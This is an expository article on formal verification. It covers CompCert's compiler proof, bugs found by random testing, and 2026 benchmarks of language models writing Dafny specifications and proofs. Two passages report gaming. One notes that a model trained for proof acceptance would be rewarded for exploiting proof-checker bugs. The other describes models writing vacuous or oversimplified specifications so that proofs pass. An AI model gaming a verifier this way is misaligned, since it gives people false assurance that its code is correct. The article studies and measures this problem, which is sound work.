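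### What CompCert's proof covers

A C compiler is far more complicated than a sort, but the main requirement is still easy to state: the compiled program should behave as the source program does. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of this property. In symbols, the theorem is:

if *Comp(S) = OK(C)* and *S ⇓ B* and *B* ∉ *Wrong*, then *C ⇓ B*

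Here *S* is any source program, and *Comp(S) = OK(C)* means that the compiler translates it into *C* without reporting an error. *S ⇓ B* means that *S* runs with behaviour *B*, which includes whether the program ends and everything it reads and writes. *Wrong* is the set of behaviours in which a program does something the language forbids, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem guarantees nothing about programs that do this. Compilation also preserves mistakes in a program's logic, so a program that adds width and height to get an area will still do so afterwards.

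Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy the theorem, much as the empty list satisfies the first specification of sorting. He left this gap on purpose. The theorem rules out silent mistranslation, and ordinary testing has to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes. Leroy wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant (now called Rocq) in which a person guides the proof and a small core program checks the result. For each pass, he proved that every step of the input program corresponds to steps of the output program with the same visible effects. Combining these proofs gives the theorem for the whole chain.

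Some parts of a pass can go unproved if a proved program checks their results. One pass assigns variables to registers, the processor's few fast storage places. Two variables that the program still needs at the same time must not share a register. Leroy found the usual method for assigning registers hard to prove correct, so CompCert uses an unproved program to choose the registers and a proved one to check the choice. If the first program puts two such variables in the same register, the second detects it and compilation stops. Proving the checker correct takes less work than proving the first program correct, because an assignment is easier to check than to find.

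### Random programs against eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers over three years for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a number calculated from their final data. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the printed numbers. If the numbers differed, they suspected the compiler in the minority. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer.

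C has 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined and another 52 for which a compiler may choose among several behaviours, so Csmith must avoid them or make sure they can't affect the program's result.

The team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other large open-source compiler project. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, supplied with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger.

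CompCert also produced wrong programs. This was the first example:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. The version CompCert compiled returned 0. Yang and colleagues traced this bug and five similar ones to the front end, which reads the source text and prepares it for the proved passes but had not been proved correct itself. Leroy's team later extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had caused these bugs.

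Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory has a 16-bit field for the amount, whose minimum is −32,768, but CompCert tried to store −44,432 in it. The description omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for an imaginary processor with a larger field. The assembler rejected the result, so no faulty program reached a user. The team also found a handful of crashes.

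They found no errors in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, but many in the optimisation passes of the other compilers. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors. Another experiment ran a million random programs through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, using the equivalent of about 2.3 years on one processor core. Every version produced wrong code, though the rate in the newest versions was only 0.0054 percent for GCC and 0.0002 percent for LLVM. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than either, which leaves fewer places for bugs, but this doesn't easily explain why they found none in the proved part.

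### Later faults and the unproved surroundings

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the faults found since then in CompCert and two modified versions of it. None of them was in the proved parts. The table combines examples from both papers.

| Fault | Location | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −1 treated as larger than 1 (2011) | Unproved front end | Wrong program, no warning |
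| Number too large for its field (2011) | Description of the processor | Assembler rejected the code |
| Array given the size of another array with the same name | Unproved front end | Wrong program, no warning |
| Memory copy confused registers on four processor types | Unproved expansion of instructions | Wrong program, no warning |
| "nand" instruction printed as "and" (modified version) | Unproved printing of instructions | Wrong program, no warning |

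Most of the later faults were in the last stage, which expands CompCert's instructions and prints them as text. Monniaux and Boulmé blame ordinary causes, such as the tedium of writing a print command for every instruction, and recommend ordinary tests. A team found the "nand" fault when compiling random programs.

Some mistakes in CompCert's processor descriptions were harmless at the time but could have caused errors later. For several processors, the description left out registers that certain instructions overwrite. CompCert never kept anything important in those registers, so its output was still right. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that relied on the description, completed a valid proof, and produced a compiler that generated wrong programs.

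Users also have to trust the proof checker. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq, but consider it very unlikely that someone would trigger one by accident and prove something false without noticing. That argument assumes that the person writing the proof isn't looking for such bugs. It would be weaker for a model trained to get proofs accepted, since training would reward the model for exploiting them.

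Proofs from different projects can't always be combined. The lead designer of seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own correctness proof, declined to rely on CompCert because the two proofs use different logics and may make different assumptions about what C code means. He considers it safer to compile with GCC and then prove that the compiled code matches the source.

The CompCert project's website describes the proof as covering "the generated executable code", which slightly overstates its scope. The proof ends before the instructions are printed, and the assembler and linker normally come from another compiler. Engineers who need the guarantee have to account for such limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers use CompCert but strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

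### The cost of a proof

Leroy's original version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The proof made up 76 percent of these lines, the compiler itself 14 percent, and the descriptions of the languages 10 percent. In a small set of trials, the programs it compiled took 12 percent longer to run than programs compiled with GCC's second level of optimisation.

Language models can now do part of this work. DafnyBench gives a model a Dafny program and its specification but removes the hints the verifier needs, and the model has to restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result has risen from about 68 to 89 percent, and that at least one model in a newer comparison succeeded on about 96 percent of the programs.

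These rates can't be converted into person-years saved on a project like CompCert. DafnyBench's programs are small and already written, and Dafny's verifier finds by itself many proof steps that a Coq user has to guide. The results do suggest that filling in a proof is becoming easy when someone has supplied a correct program and specification.

### When the model also writes the specification

A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by specifying very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the 164 HumanEval problems in Dafny ten times each, using a method published by other researchers. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs, but only 5.3 percent of those accepted had any `ensures` line, which states what must be true of a program's result. For the rest, Dafny proved that the program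 ends and obeys rules such as never reading past the end of a list, but nothing about whether its answers were right.

Vempaty and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, 1.9 percent, which counts only programs whose `ensures` lines refer to a condition defined in a separate specification. This excludes useful conditions written directly into the line, so 5.3 percent is fairer. They blame the way people report such results more than the method. The method didn't require `ensures` lines, and it put the expected answers into statements that Dafny assumes are true during the proof and checks only when the program runs, as in an ordinary test.

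A benchmark therefore has to judge the specification as well as the proof. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) does this by requiring two proofs in Dafny. The first shows that the code meets the specification, and the second shows that the specification allows only what the code does. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, but its specification requires only a result at least as large as the first number. For 3 and 5, the code returns 5, but the specification also allows 3, 4 or 100. The second proof therefore fails, and the solution gets no credit.

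The second proof would also expose the flaw in the first specification of sorting, which allows many lists besides the empty one. But suppose a model specifies that the output must be empty and writes a program that returns an empty list. The program matches the specification exactly, but neither has anything to do with sorting. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which one language model translates the specification back into ordinary language and another compares the translation with the request.

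The double proof can also reject correct code with a faithful specification. For example, if a request allows any position where a number occurs in a list, a faithful specification permits several answers, but the code returns only one. Dafny may also fail to find a proof that exists.

Zeng and colleagues gave models four attempts at each of about 300 newly composed problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote valid Dafny code for 73.8 percent of them but solved none, although it had solved 75.8 percent of the problems in CloverBench, an older and simple set. GPT-5 made code and specification match most often, on 2.65 percent of the new problems, but it often did so by simplifying the task until the solution no longer met the request.

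VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark described by Vempaty and colleagues, checks a specification by turning its conditions into a small program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the sorting example, the conditions would have to accept 1, 3, 3 and reject the empty list. This check can miss a gap in the specification if none of the wrong outputs reveals it, so the problem of choosing enough tests now applies to the specification.

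| Benchmark | How it judges the specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Supplies it in advance | About 89% (best single model) |
| VeriEquivBench, new problems | Proves that it matches the code, then a model compares it with the request | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | Runs it on right and wrong outputs | 5.5% (GPT-5.5), 1.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

VCG, a system of seven cooperating agents that Vempaty and colleagues built with Claude Opus 4.7, reached 7.8 percent on the same VeriContest problems. They warn against a direct comparison, because VCG could repair its work after a failed proof and the runs differed in other ways. The models tested on VeriEquivBench date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The low rates on the last two benchmarks are for a much harder task than restoring hints, since the model has to produce the specification, the program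 and the proof.

VCG's failures show how much a specification can miss even when a system is designed to write a meaningful one. VCG proves every program it delivers against a separate specification. Yet 14.8 percent of the programs it delivered for the VeriContest problems failed hidden tests, as did 11.5 percent of those for a set of simpler problems. The most likely cause is a specification that did not match the problem, though some of the tests may be wrong, and VCG translates its programs from Dafny into Rust after the proof, which could add errors.

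People make such mistakes too. Experts had written 50 programs with specifications for an earlier collection. Reviewers had already found faulty specifications in five of them, and Zeng and colleagues found nine more programs with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code. They could repair only eight of the 14. Some of the faults are slight. In Zeng and colleagues' main example, the specification of a function that swaps the first and last elements of an array doesn't state that the array keeps its length, but arrays in Dafny can't change length.

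*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software with formal proofs, divides trust in a proof into the formal question of whether it follows the rules of its logic and the informal question of whether the theorem means what people think it means. A machine can answer the first. For the second, Leroy suggests that experts read the language descriptions and test them by running them. These descriptions take up about 4,200 lines in CompCert. Nobody has to read the 32,000 lines of proof to trust them, because a machine can check them.

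A proof therefore saves the most reading when the specification is much shorter than the program. This is true of sorting, where the same two conditions specify the result of any method, however elaborate. The leap-year rule, by contrast, is about as long as the function that implements it. Someone who believes that no century year is a leap year would make the same mistake in both, and the verifier would accept the proof even though the function wrongly treats 2000 as an ordinary year.
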